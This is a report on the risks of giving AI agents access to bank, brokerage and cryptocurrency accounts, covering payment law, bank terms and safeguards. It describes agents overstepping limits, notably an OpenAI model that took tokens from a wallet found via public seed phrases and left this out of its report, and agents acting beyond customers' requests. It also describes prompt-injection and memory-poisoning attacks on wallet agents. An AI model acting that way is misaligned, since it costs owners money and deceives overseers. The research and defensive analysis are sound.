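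The agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. That would be unnecessary if agents only ever did low-risk work. The low-risk rule is probably a starting point, because the agencies advise extending an agent's access in stages. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containing risk over efficiency.

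Singapore's advice is more permissive. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), judges risk by factors including the scope of an agent's actions, whether they can be reversed and how autonomous the agent is. A legal summary, Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, also lists access to sensitive data and how much error the field of work can tolerate. IMDA considers constant human oversight impractical at scale. It suggests that organisations limit an agent's tools and access at the planning stage and require approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action.

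The Five Eyes rule would probably forbid a company from letting an agent pay suppliers, while Singapore's framework would allow it within limits. A capped account for routine bills might satisfy both, if the company could show that the most it could lose was small.

### Least autonomy

Working out what an account makes possible is harder when several agents work together. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege, which covers what an agent can access, is insufficient here because agents can combine permissions that look harmless separately. Parisel proposes adding least autonomy, which also covers what the agent could bring about through other agents it can influence.

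Parisel arranges a company's systems as a tree, with the whole company at the root and its divisions as branches. His version of the blast radius measures how far apart two actions are in that tree:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2<sup>−(2*D* + 1)</sup>.

Here *D* is the depth at which the branches containing the two systems meet, with the root at 0, and *F* is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that rises with the systems' sensitivity. In his invented company, a pair of sensitive systems in finance and engineering, which meet one level below the root, scores about 0.22, while a pair that meets only at the root scores 0.875.

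He then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can message each other. He leaves out any arrow whose actions span less of the tree than a threshold the company sets. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do itself, plus everything that agents further along the arrows can do.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

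- No agent's effective autonomy spans more of the tree than a set budget allows.
- The company has expressly authorised every arrow.
- No agents can combine to defeat an approval or to bridge areas that the company wants to keep apart.

In one of Parisel's examples, an agent that wants access to a release writes evidence into a queue, and a second agent reads it and decides whether to grant access. Both agents are within budget, and the company has authorised the flow from the first to the second. The arrangement still fails because the first agent can influence the decision on its own request.

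The same thing can happen in a household where one agent adds bills from the woman's email to a list and another pays them. Withholding the bank account from the email agent does little good unless she also checks the list.

The theory isn't enough to decide whether to withhold a savings account. It doesn't model financial loss, and it measures the distance between systems, so the distance between reading a balance and emptying the account is zero. The company also has to choose the threshold and the budget. Parisel leaves measuring the screening's precision to future work, so the screening may flag many harmless arrangements.

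### The cost of withholding

An owner who withholds an account gives up some useful work. Anthropic found that when its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped on its own, it did so to ask for missing credentials or access 12 per cent of the time. Some of those missing permissions presumably protected something, while others only delayed the job. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. This is a developer's estimate for its own product, based on a comparison with freelance job postings, but if it is roughly right, owners who refuse access are giving up increasingly valuable work.

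She can compare that cost with the expected loss. If, again for illustration, each of the 1,040 tasks saves her two minutes and her time is worth $25 an hour, the agent saves her about 35 hours a year, worth about $870. That is well above the $65 expected loss on the card but below the $3,200 on the wallet. It would justify giving the agent a wallet holding up to about $1,300, if she could afford to lose that much. Withholding an account rarely costs her the full $870, because the agent can still prepare payments for her to send.

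A strict refusal can also backfire. If a service offers no limited access, an owner with work waiting may give in and share her full password. Neither Stein nor Anthropic counts how often this happens.

Users do best to withhold few accounts and offer a practical substitute for each. For example, a user could put $200 on a prepaid card and let the agent pay small bills with it. If a service accepts only the user's full password, the user has to judge the access by the most they could lose through it. They would then withhold a savings account even if the agent only needed to read the balance, and would do better to download the statement themselves.

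## Bank, brokerage and payment accounts

How money leaves an account determines whether the owner can undo a wrong payment, and who pays if she can't. A US checking account can usually send money by debit card, through the banks' clearing network, by wire and by instant payment. An agent with the owner's password can use any of these that the bank's website offers, and it may pick the hardest to reverse because it is the quickest.

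Suppose the woman with the subscriptions asks her agent to pay a $2,000 deposit to a roofer, and the agent pays a different roofer with a similar name. Nobody has deceived the agent, and the bank does what the agent asks.

### How the money leaves and whether it comes back

The table gives the usual US rules for that payment. ACH is the Automated Clearing House, the network US banks use to exchange payments in batches.

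| Method | Reversal window | Who bears the $2,000 if the wrong roofer won't return it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 60 days from the statement under federal law, and often 120 days under card-network rules | Usually the roofer |
| ACH payment that her bank sends | Five banking days | The owner, if the roofer's account is empty |
| ACH debit that the roofer collects | 60 days for a personal account, usually two banking days for a business | The roofer, if she did not authorise the debit; otherwise the owner |
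| Wire | Until her bank sends it, or 30 minutes for most consumer transfers abroad | The owner |
| Instant payment | None | The owner |

A credit card gives her the best chance of recovering the money. If she disputes the charge, the card issuer can take the payment back from the roofer's bank through a chargeback, which covers fraud, billing errors and goods that never arrive. The roofer could contest it with evidence such as a signed order, but he has none and has done no work for her, so she would probably win. She would probably lose if the agent had bought a non-refundable sofa she didn't want, because the shop would have delivered what the agent ordered, and chargebacks don't cover purchases the buyer merely regrets.

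A cardholder may also find it hard to claim fraud after letting an agent use her card. Citibank's agreement for one store card makes the cardholder pay for purchases by anyone she allows to use the account, even if she did not intend to be responsible for them. American Express, by contrast, is extending its purchase protection to agents' transactions, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*.

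Either the payer's bank sends an ACH payment or the recipient collects it. If her bank sends the $2,000, it can also send a reversal within five banking days, because the money went to the wrong recipient. The reversal will fail if the roofer has already emptied his account. If the agent types her account number into the roofer's website and he collects the money, she has 60 days to ask her bank to return it. But she has to state that she did not authorise the debit, and it isn't clear that she can honestly say so when her own agent entered the number. A company usually has only two banking days to ask for a return, so one that checks its account every Friday will find most unauthorised debits too late.

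Banks send wires one at a time, so a sender may have only minutes to insist on cancelling before her bank passes the order on. After that, the recipient's bank has to agree, and it will often ask the recipient first. The sender would also struggle to argue that she hadn't authorised the wire. Citibank's wire terms, for example, treat any request as duly authorised if it follows a successful sign-on with the customer's credentials.

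Instant payments arrive within seconds at any hour, and on the two main US networks, RTP and FedNow, they are final. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient doesn't have to return it. Zelle, a service for paying people by phone number or email address, works much the same way once the recipient has enrolled. The Zelle terms in JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), the contract for its online and mobile banking, include a section headed "No Purchase Protection".

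If an agent pays the wrong roofer by mistake, the roofer usually has no right to keep the money, whatever payment method the agent used. But the account holder may have to sue him to get it back, and he may have spent it.

### Trades in a brokerage account

A brokerage account allows trades as well as payments. The owner can cancel an order only until it is filled. After that, she can reverse the trade only at the current market price. If the agent buys $2,000 of the wrong shares and they fall 5 per cent before she notices, she loses $100. If it sells shares she has held for years, she may owe tax on the gain even if she buys them back the same afternoon.

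Waghmare and Sufi classify an act as compensable only if the cost of correcting it is known and limited. Nobody knows in advance how far a share price will move, so a mistaken trade is closer to their "hard to recover" class. An agent that can borrow against the account or sell options may lose more than the owner deposited.

Researchers cited in Fortune (2026) point out that a single failure by an agent in a brokerage account can cause an immediate loss. Because no improvement to the model can rule out such a failure, they propose a settlement protocol that sets in advance what happens financially when an agent fails. The protocol would help determine who pays, but it needs someone willing to guarantee the payment.

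### What US law treats as unauthorised

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E set how much of a loss the bank must absorb on debit card, ACH and instant payments from a personal account. Credit cards have their own rules. Regulation E does not cover wires, securities trades or business accounts.

The regulation protects consumers against unauthorised transfers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person an "access device", the transfer counts as unauthorised only if she had already told the bank that the person's transfers were no longer authorised.

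The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, reads "access device" broadly. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* lists debit cards, PINs, telephone payment codes and other means a consumer may use to start a transfer. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) expressly includes a username and password as an access device.

If a thief uses a stolen card or code, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports the theft. She bears at most $50 if she reports it within two business days of learning of it, and at most $500 if she takes longer. If she fails to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, she has unlimited liability for later transfers that the bank could have stopped had she reported in time.

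Let *A* be what the thief takes during the two business days and *B* what he takes after them but before she reports. Up to the 60-day deadline, a consumer who reports late bears

min(500, min(50, *A*) + *B*) dollars.

In the CFPB's example, a consumer learns on Monday that someone has stolen her card but doesn't report it until Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, she is liable for $500. If he takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she is liable for $150.

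The two-day reporting period starts when the cardholder learns of the theft. In an example from Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a thief steals a card on Monday and uses it on Tuesday to take $35. The owner finds out on Wednesday and reports it on Friday, which is soon enough for the $50 cap, so she loses the $35. Card network rules may protect her further. Under Visa's zero-liability rule, as BankersOnline (2010) describes it, she would lose nothing.

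The law also puts the burden on the bank to prove that a transfer was authorised, and the bank can't raise the caps on a customer's liability even if she was careless, for instance by writing her PIN on her card. A woman who promptly reports a thief's $2,000 transfer loses $50, and the bank loses $1,950. If the law treats the transfer as authorised, she loses all $2,000.

### Mistaken agents and hijacked agents

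If an agent pays the wrong roofer, its owner probably bears the loss. The owner gave the agent her password, which is an access device. Under the official interpretation of Regulation E, a consumer who gives a relative or co-worker access is fully liable when that person exceeds the authority she gave, until she notifies the bank. The owner would be liable in the same way if the rule treats an agent like a co-worker.

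Arguing that an agent isn't a person does little to help the consumer. In the text that Lexaris reproduces, the regulation defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, and software is neither. But if the "person" is the company that runs the agent, the consumer gave that company access, so the exception applies. If the agent is only her tool, like a browser, she initiated the payment herself. And if no person other than the consumer initiated the transfer, it doesn't meet the definition of unauthorised.

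The customer has a better argument if an attacker hijacked the agent with a planted instruction. The attacker is a person, she gave him neither authority nor an access device, and she received no benefit. The official interpretation also counts a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device by fraud. The bank would reply that the attacker never had the device, and that the agent made the transfer with a password she had willingly given it. The dispute is over who "initiated" the payment, and the regulation was written long before an attacker could get an AI agent to make one.

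Officials have not settled who is liable when an AI agent makes a transfer the customer did not want. National Law Review (2026) reports that regulators have indicated that customer authorisation and liability may need to be clarified when software executes transactions. In November, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, who should be responsible for a rogue agent's transfer, and she declined to take a definite position, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told a House committee in September that AI companies should be liable for what they build, but such liability would give a customer a claim against the developer, not a refund from her bank.

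*Who's liable when a customer's AI agent authorizes the wrong payment?* (2026), an interview with Kelvin Chen of the Consumer Bankers Association published by the banking software company Backbase, said in August that nobody had a clear answer and that the bank was left with the unresolved liability. Banks have since tried to shift that liability to customers. Until a court or regulator decides, customers should assume that they will bear the full loss if an agent makes a mistaken payment, and that they may have to fight for a refund if someone hijacks the agent.

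Wires give a consumer less protection because a different body of law, the Uniform Commercial Code, governs them. If the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, it may not have to refund even a wire sent by a thief. That standard is better suited to companies that negotiate security procedures with their banks than to consumers, who accept the online terms.

Dryhurst and Mezzino (2026) reported on 2 December that a Bank of America customer accepted a video call from someone posing as bank staff. The caller took control of his phone and moved $106,000 from his checking and savings accounts to another bank. Bank of America heard of the fraud within minutes but denied his claims, arguing that the transfers were wires and therefore not covered by the federal limits on liability. No AI agent was involved, but an agent with full access could also send money by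 wire, and its owner might then face the same argument.

### British and European rules

British and EU law also distinguish authorised from unauthorised payments. A UK bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most £35 of the loss (€50 in the EU). But she can bear the whole loss if she was grossly negligent with her credentials, and a bank might argue that typing her password into an agent meets that standard. US law has no such exception for carelessness.

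The UK protects customers more than the US does when a fraudster tricks them into making a payment themselves. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most such victims for domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 a claim. The scheme doesn't cover honest mistakes, so it wouldn't reimburse $2,000 sent to the wrong roofer. It's also unclear whether deceiving a customer's agent counts as deceiving the customer.

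### The events of autumn 2026

In October 2026, US banks began saying publicly that they would block outside agents. National Law Review traces the timing to Muse, a personal assistant Meta had launched several weeks earlier. On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts. Citi and Charles Schwab set out similar positions three days later.

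Axios then reported that banks were detecting agents inside customer accounts and that some agents seemed to go beyond what customers had asked for. Some had apparently contacted call centres on their own. According to Mint's account of the Axios report, banks were also making "day after" plans in case an incident cut customers off from their accounts. Gulf News reported that two people familiar with the banks' restrictions confirmed them to Reuters on 22 October.

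Gulf News found no confirmed customer losses in either report. Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents, but a spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". A banking source warned Reuters against calling the activity unauthorised when customers had shared their logins voluntarily. Some agents that seemed to banks to be acting alone may have been following their owners' instructions.

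How well banks can detect agents is also uncertain. The same source said that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' credentials. But a firm that works with banks wrote in Digital Transactions (June 2026) that its clients could not reliably tell an agent from a customer. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that his firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts by agents to move client money each week. That count is small for a large broker, but it excludes any agents that Schwab mistook for clients.

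### What the banks' terms say

The banks now agree on who should pay for an agent's mistakes, but they differ on whether an agent may log in. The table draws on the banks' own documents where possible, and otherwise on National Law Review, More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* and EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*.

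| Institution | Can an outside agent use the customer's login? | Who answers for what the agent does? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No, under the terms it revised in autumn 2026 | The customer, including when the agent exceeds its authority | JPMorgan Chase; More |
| Citi | No | The customer, even if the login leaks from the AI service | National Law Review; More |
| Wells Fargo | Yes, at the customer's own risk, though the bank may block it | The customer | National Law Review |
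| Bank of America | The bank tells customers never to share a login | The customer | More |
| PNC | Not for transactions, unless PNC permits them | The customer | EURweb; TechRadar |
| Charles Schwab | No, it blocks unauthorised agents | Its chief executive spoke of blocking, not liability | National Law Review |

JPMorgan's agreement dated 18 March 2026 already made customers responsible if an agent misread their instructions, did something unintended or exceeded its authority. The autumn revision also banned third parties from using the login at all. Sources disagree about when the revision took effect. More and Realtid's *Bankerna* give 27 October 2026, while National Law Review gives 1 January 2027. JPMorgan promises advance notice of most changes that would hurt customers, so January may be when the revised terms reach existing customers, though this is a guess.

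Under the March agreement, JPMorgan will also treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own and has no obligation to investigate whether they were valid. The bank won't automatically screen what an agent does for "predictability, practicality or appropriateness". The customer has to monitor the agent herself, which removes some of the convenience of having one.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that, under terms that took effect on 24 November, the bank may treat requests made through an AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The bank already had a similar rule for human delegates. Its May agreement let customers appoint delegates either to view an account or to transact in it, and treated a delegate's transactions as authorised even if the customer "did not want or intend" them.

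The new Wells Fargo terms also require a customer to withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that she did so and produce it on request. According to American Banker, a trade newspaper cited by Realtid, Wells Fargo appeared to be the first bank to tie liability to such proof. But JPMorgan's agreement had contained a similar requirement since at least March. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer could prove that she had told her agent to stop and it carried on anyway. Under Regulation E, the exception for shared access ends when the customer notifies the bank, so she should tell the bank as well as the agent. She should also change her password.

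Citi's terms, which it revised in November, are the broadest. If an AI service leaks a customer's login, Citi may treat transactions a stranger makes with that login as authorised by the customer. This provision is also the most open to challenge, because the customer never gave the stranger access. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let banks contract out of its consumer protections, and Citi's own terms apply subject to the law. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that the banks' warnings don't automatically override federal protections. The terms therefore matter most where the law is unclear, and for businesses, which Regulation E doesn't protect.

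### Whether banks should let agents move money

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argued in November that agents should not yet have access to financial accounts. It warned that a successful prompt injection could let a fraudster empty an account, and said models' resistance to such attacks is "not nearly good enough", according to FedScoop. The newest models resist far more of these attacks than models from the start of the year did, so whether the resistance is good enough depends on which agent a customer uses. But the bank can't choose a customer's agent and may not even know that she is using one.

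After the Axios report, the technology investor David Sacks argued for letting agents access accounts. The Blaze (2026) quotes him as saying that most of the activity was customers sharing credentials with agents that acted for them, which might break a bank's terms but was not a cyberattack. He wanted banks to support agents that users direct, and cited American Express, which lets customers connect their accounts to Muse and then limit or revoke the access.

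Sacks also called read-only access a sensible interim step and said that full access with a user's own credentials needed more caution. His view on giving an agent a banking password is therefore fairly close to the banks' view. He and the banks disagree about whether a bank should build an official way for agents to make limited payments. Without one, customers who want an agent to pay their bills have to hand over their password, which is the riskiest arrangement for everyone.

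The banks also have money at stake. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move household savings from checking accounts that pay about 0.1 per cent to alternatives that pay 3.3 to 5 per cent. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. On a balance of $10,000, the customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of about $10.

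Such transfers could benefit each customer and still cause trouble for the banking system. Banks fund loans with deposits they expect to stay put, and thousands of agents seeking the same interest rate could withdraw them at once. At the same Senate hearing, Gallego raised the possibility of a bank run. Regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, according to National Law Review.

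Banks also earn money from the channel they prefer. Reuters' *JPMorgan secures deals with fintech aggregators over fees to access data* (2025) reported that JPMorgan would be paid when outside apps read customers' data through intermediaries such as Plaid. According to PaymentsJournal, these deals covered more than 95 per cent of data requests. Several banks are also building their own agents, and Citi doesn't impose the extra liability on customers who use its in-house tools.

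These interests are a good reason to doubt that security is the banks' only motive, but they don't make an agent with a password any safer, and the customer would bear the loss whatever her bank's reasons were. She can also collect most of the extra interest without letting an agent move her money. An agent that can only read her balance can tell her that $10,000 is sitting idle, and she can move it herself in a few minutes.

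### Read-only connections

JPMorgan, Citi and other banks that refuse agents logging in with customers' passwords still let customers share data through approved intermediaries. These connections are read-only, and the bank enforces that limit, which it couldn't do if the agent used the customer's login. In November, Anthropic launched a tool of this kind. Under30CEO's *AI Financial Assistant Risks Shift to You as Banks Rewrite Terms* (2026) says it is marketed as unable to move funds. Google has added a read-only feature to its Gemini assistant, through Google Wallet, for analysing spending and tracking payments.

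Even with read-only access, an agent can learn from a year of transactions where a customer works, which doctors she sees and when she is usually away. JPMorgan warns that its privacy policies do not apply to an agent and that it does not control how the agent's provider uses or stores her data.

Stolen data can also help a criminal take money. A caller who can name her last three payments will sound much more like her bank. If the connection reveals her full account and routing numbers, a thief could use them to attempt an ACH debit. She would have 60 days to dispute it, and a stronger case than with the roofer because neither she nor her agent had agreed to it. Even so, she should choose a connection that withholds those numbers.

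A read-only agent can still give bad advice. JPMorgan says that the account information on its website and app is not the official record and may need correction. If an agent overlooks a pending payment and tells the account holder that she can afford a roofer, she may overdraw the account herself. She should check the balance before any large payment, whether or not an agent suggested it.

The future availability and price of these connections are also uncertain. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule that would have required US banks to share data, free of charge, with apps a customer had authorised. A federal court blocked enforcement, and the first compliance date, in April 2026, passed without effect. The CFPB sent a revised proposal for White House review in August. European regulators already require banks to share this data for free, as PaymentsJournal notes.

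Most households would do best to withhold their bank and brokerage logins, let the agent read transactions if they are comfortable sharing them, and send payments themselves. For an agent that pays small bills, a capped card is better than a checking account because the cardholder can dispute a wrong charge. A company has even more reason to keep its main account away from an agent, because it has less time than a household to return a debit and Regulation E does not protect it.

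## Cryptocurrency wallets

If the woman whose agent paid the wrong roofer had given it a cryptocurrency wallet instead of a bank account, she would have had no bank to ask for help. She could only have asked the roofer to return the money.

A wallet is an app or device that stores a private key, a long secret number. The coins are entries in a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. When the owner pays someone, the wallet signs a transfer with the key, and the computers check the signature and the balance before recording the transfer. They don't check who signed or why. Unless the owner has set limits, an agent with the key can do anything with the coins that the owner can.

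Most wallets also have a seed phrase, usually 12 or 24 ordinary words, that software can use to recover the key if the owner loses her phone. One phrase often produces the keys to many addresses, including ones she creates later. She can't change it like a password, so if she pastes it into an agent's settings even once, the only sure remedy is to move everything to a new wallet with a new phrase. A copy in a password manager is just as exposed if an agent can open the manager.

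Transfers also become final quickly. Solana takes seconds. Ethereum usually records a transfer within seconds and makes it final in about a quarter of an hour. Bitcoin has no fixed point of finality, but it adds a block of transfers about every ten minutes, and each new block makes a reversal less likely. The sender may be able to replace a transfer before the network records it, but after that she can't reverse it, even if it isn't yet final. To get the money back, she depends on the recipient's goodwill or a court, and she may not know who the recipient is.

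### Exchanges and stablecoins

Coins held at an exchange are a partial exception. A company such as Coinbase keeps the private keys, and its customers log in much as they would at a bank. The exchange can hold a suspicious withdrawal for review or send coins only to addresses the customer has approved. Many exchanges also issue API keys that let a program trade but not withdraw, so an agent with one can still lose a lot of money on bad trades but can't send the coins to a stranger. Once a withdrawal has left the exchange, it is as final as any other cryptocurrency transfer.

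Stablecoins are tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually a dollar each. Tether and Circle, the largest issuers, can freeze their tokens at a particular address. This sometimes stops a thief, if the victim or the police reach the issuer before the thief swaps the tokens for something nobody can freeze. But a freeze doesn't automatically return the money, and a customer whose agent paid the wrong roofer can't count on getting one.

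### Token allowances

An agent can put the tokens in a wallet at risk without sending any of them. With many tokens, the owner can grant a token allowance, which permits another address to take up to a set amount of that token from her wallet. Trading services that run as smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, need an allowance to collect the tokens she is selling. They often request an unlimited one so that she doesn't have to approve every trade.

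Suppose a user has $200 in a stablecoin and asks her agent to swap $20 of it for something else. To make the swap, the agent grants the trading contract an unlimited allowance. Six months later she adds $5,000 of the same stablecoin. If an attacker then finds a flaw in the contract, he may be able to take all $5,180 without a new signature from her or the agent. To prevent this, she has to revoke the allowance. Taking the key away from the agent wouldn't help, because the contract doesn't need the key. The swap would have used up an allowance of $20.

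Halborn's *Month in Review: Top DeFi Hacks of May 2026* describes how an attacker took $1.4 million through existing allowances to Ekubo Protocol, a trading service, by exploiting a verification error in one of its contracts. The theft did not require an agent to make a mistake that day.

### Experiments on agents with wallets

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tested ElizaOS, free software for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. They gave an ElizaOS agent an Ethereum wallet and an account on X, then replied to it on X, asking it to transfer 0.001 ETH, Ethereum's currency, to "my other account". The agent made the transfer, first on a test network and then with real money. ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the model, and the wallet's key never leaked, but the model could still make payments from the wallet.

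Instructing the model to treat replies as data stopped that attack, so the researchers planted false memories instead. ElizaOS stored conversations from all its users and platforms in a shared database, and a Discord message was enough to insert a fake exchange. When another user asked the agent on X to send ETH, it treated the fake exchange as its own history and sent the ETH to the attacker. The user had asked for a transfer, so checking for a genuine request would not have caught the theft.

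To measure how often such attacks work, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a benchmark with more than 150 blockchain tasks and 500 attacks. They placed the attacks in data the agent looked up or in its memory. Attacks in the data almost never worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but planted memories worked 55.1 per cent of the time even against the most advanced model they tested. Telling agents to ask for confirmation before paying gave little protection against the subtler memories, such as one that described a vote as already approved, with no confirmation required.

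Extra training worked better, cutting the success rate of 121 memory attacks on simple tasks from 85.1 to 1.7 per cent for Qwen 2.5, an open model. However, the training examples also contained memory attacks, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would handle a new kind of attack.

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) tested newer models, giving Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku a wallet on a local test blockchain. Each model attempted ten tasks, six of which contained planted instructions. Both ignored a fake invoice, and Opus refused a fraudulent giveaway and a request to hand over ownership of a vault. Haiku reported that it had tried to comply with both, but a safety filter in the software running it blocked the attempts.

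Both models were tricked by a fake bridge, a service that falsely claims to move coins to another blockchain. A deposit into it looks the same as a deposit into a real bridge, so reading the request more carefully would not have helped. Twenty runs are too few to give a success rate, and the agents knew they were in a test, which may have made them more cautious.

### Reported losses

Losses from agents' wallets have had several causes, and a better model would have prevented only some of them. AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ETH in March 2025. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes the agent's maintainer as saying that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation" and that someone had broken into the agent's dashboard. If so, this was an attack on ordinary software, which a more robust model would not have stopped.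 Nobody had published a technical analysis at the time, and The Block also raised the possibility that the attacker had manipulated the agent through social media posts.

The AI agent Lobstar Wilde lost money through an error in February 2026. Its developer, Nick Pash, had given it a wallet to trade with, and a stranger on X openly asked it for 4 SOL, Solana's currency. According to ChainCatcher, the intended transfer was about 52,439 of the agent's LOBSTAR tokens, worth roughly 4 SOL, but the agent sent 52,439,283. One suggested cause is a misplaced decimal point. Pash traced the error to a tool failure that had forced a restart, after which the agent recovered its personality from the logs but not the correct state of its wallet.

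The size of that loss depends on how one values the tokens. In a post reproduced by ForkLog, the agent put it at a quarter of a million dollars. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) gives about $442,000 at the market price but reports that the recipient sold part of the tokens for only about $40,000. A limit of $1,000 per payment would have stopped the transfer at any of these valuations.

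The clearest attack on a model came on 4 May 2026. Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency trades from typed instructions, had automatically created a wallet for the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that an attacker posted a payment instruction in Morse code. Grok translated it into English in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot, and the bot sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, worth between $155,000 and $200,000. The cause was partly an ordinary software fault. An earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored replies from Grok, but its developers left that block out when they rewrote the software.

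BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr as saying that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet. In practice, anyone who could get Grok to repeat a sentence could also control the wallet. The recipient soon sold the tokens, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. Bankr's developer said that 80 per cent of the funds were returned, but the blockchain did not force the attacker to return them.

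Two weeks later an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets, and the cause is less clear. In Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System*, the founder of the security firm SlowMist says the attacker deceived the AI agent, while one victim suspected that the attacker had instead obtained private keys. Bankr voluntarily promised to reimburse everyone. It told victims to abandon the affected wallets and set up new ones with new seed phrases on a clean device.

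An agent can also use a wallet that nobody has given it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a June incident in which OpenAI asked an internal model to get a trading app running on an Ethereum test network. The model needed tokens for fees and failed to get free ones. It then searched 362 addresses linked to publicly known seed phrases until it found one with enough tokens, and spent them. Nobody had attacked the model, and it had not misread the task. According to its logs, it considered whether it had permission and decided that spending tokens of almost no value was acceptable.

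The model didn't mention the spending in its final report, and OpenAI discovered it three months later. The money was trivial, but the method would work on real coins. An agent that can search a computer has access to any seed phrase stored there in a text file, even if the owner didn't intend it.

### Limits outside the model

A spending cap limits losses whether they come from an attack, a break-in or a misplaced decimal point. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends hard permission boundaries around actions such as granting allowances, transferring and signing. It also advises taking payment details from the user's original intent, not from the raw conversation, where an attacker may have added text.

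The simplest way to limit an agent is to give it a separate wallet with a small balance. For finer control, the owner can keep her coins in a smart-contract wallet, a program on the blockchain that checks each transfer against rules she has set. She can give the agent a session key that expires after a set time, such as an hour or a week, and cap what that key can spend. The contract can also block payments to anyone not on her list of payees.

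A list of approved payees would have kept Grok's tokens from the attacker. But Patlan and colleagues point out that such a list is inconvenient for anyone who often pays new addresses, and that it fails if an attacker can edit it. The agent's key should therefore not be able to change the wallet's rules.

Some wallets require several signatures, such as any two of three keys. The agent can then prepare a payment with its own key, but the owner has to add hers. This separation of privilege fails if the agent can find her key or if she signs without looking. A less restrictive option is a time delay, where the contract holds a large transfer for, say, a day, and she can cancel it in the meantime. This reversal window is of little use without an alert. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* reports that attackers who had deceived people at Drift Protocol,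 a trading platform, drained about $285 million from it in twelve minutes. No AI agent was to blame, but people checking once a day would have been too late to stop the theft.

Ghosh compared several of these limits in 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them harmful. A fixed list of permitted contracts, actions and recipients prevented harm in 71.4 per cent of the harmful scenarios but blocked a sixth of the legitimate ones. Simulating each transaction before signing it prevented harm in only 57.9 per cent, mainly because an attacker can change the conditions between the simulation and the payment. For example, he might raise the fee on a token he controls so that most of the payment goes to him.

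Ghosh's system also writes the expected result into the transaction. The contract cancels the whole transaction if either the wallet or the payee would end up with less than expected. The system prevented harm in 93.6 per cent of the harmful scenarios and let 97.5 per cent of the legitimate ones through. Ghosh designed both the system and the attacks, so real attackers may do better.

All nine of the system's failures to prevent harm came from one tactic, in which the agent made 20 to 30 trades that each lost about 1.8 per cent to the attacker. Every trade was within the rules, and only a loss limit of $5,000 per session stopped the trading, after the attacker had taken between $4,530 and $4,760. Owners should therefore treat a cap as a sum they might lose in each session, because the count restarts with every new one.

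Adding a second AI model as a reviewer is a weaker safeguard. On a subset of the scenarios, the reviewer prevented 58.3 per cent of the attacks. In one type of attack, the attacker later replaced the trading contract. The reviewer approved two of five such cases without a simulation, and all five when Ghosh also showed it a simulation that showed no problems.

### The case for agents with wallets

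Supporters' strongest argument for agent wallets is that they can make payments too small for a card. Card processors usually charge the seller a fixed fee of tens of cents per payment, so a seller who charged one cent for a web page or database query would lose money. In 2025 Coinbase introduced x402, a payment standard named after a little-used web response code meaning "payment required". An agent requests a page, the server replies with a price, and the agent signs a stablecoin payment and gets the page.

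Supporters say a cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent buy data or computing power from a seller it has never dealt with, at any hour and in any country, without opening an account or waiting for a person. They see irreversible payments as an advantage because the seller needn't fear a chargeback. Even Patlan and colleagues, who showed how easily such agents lose money, argue that manual confirmation defeats the purpose of automating so much and should be a last resort.

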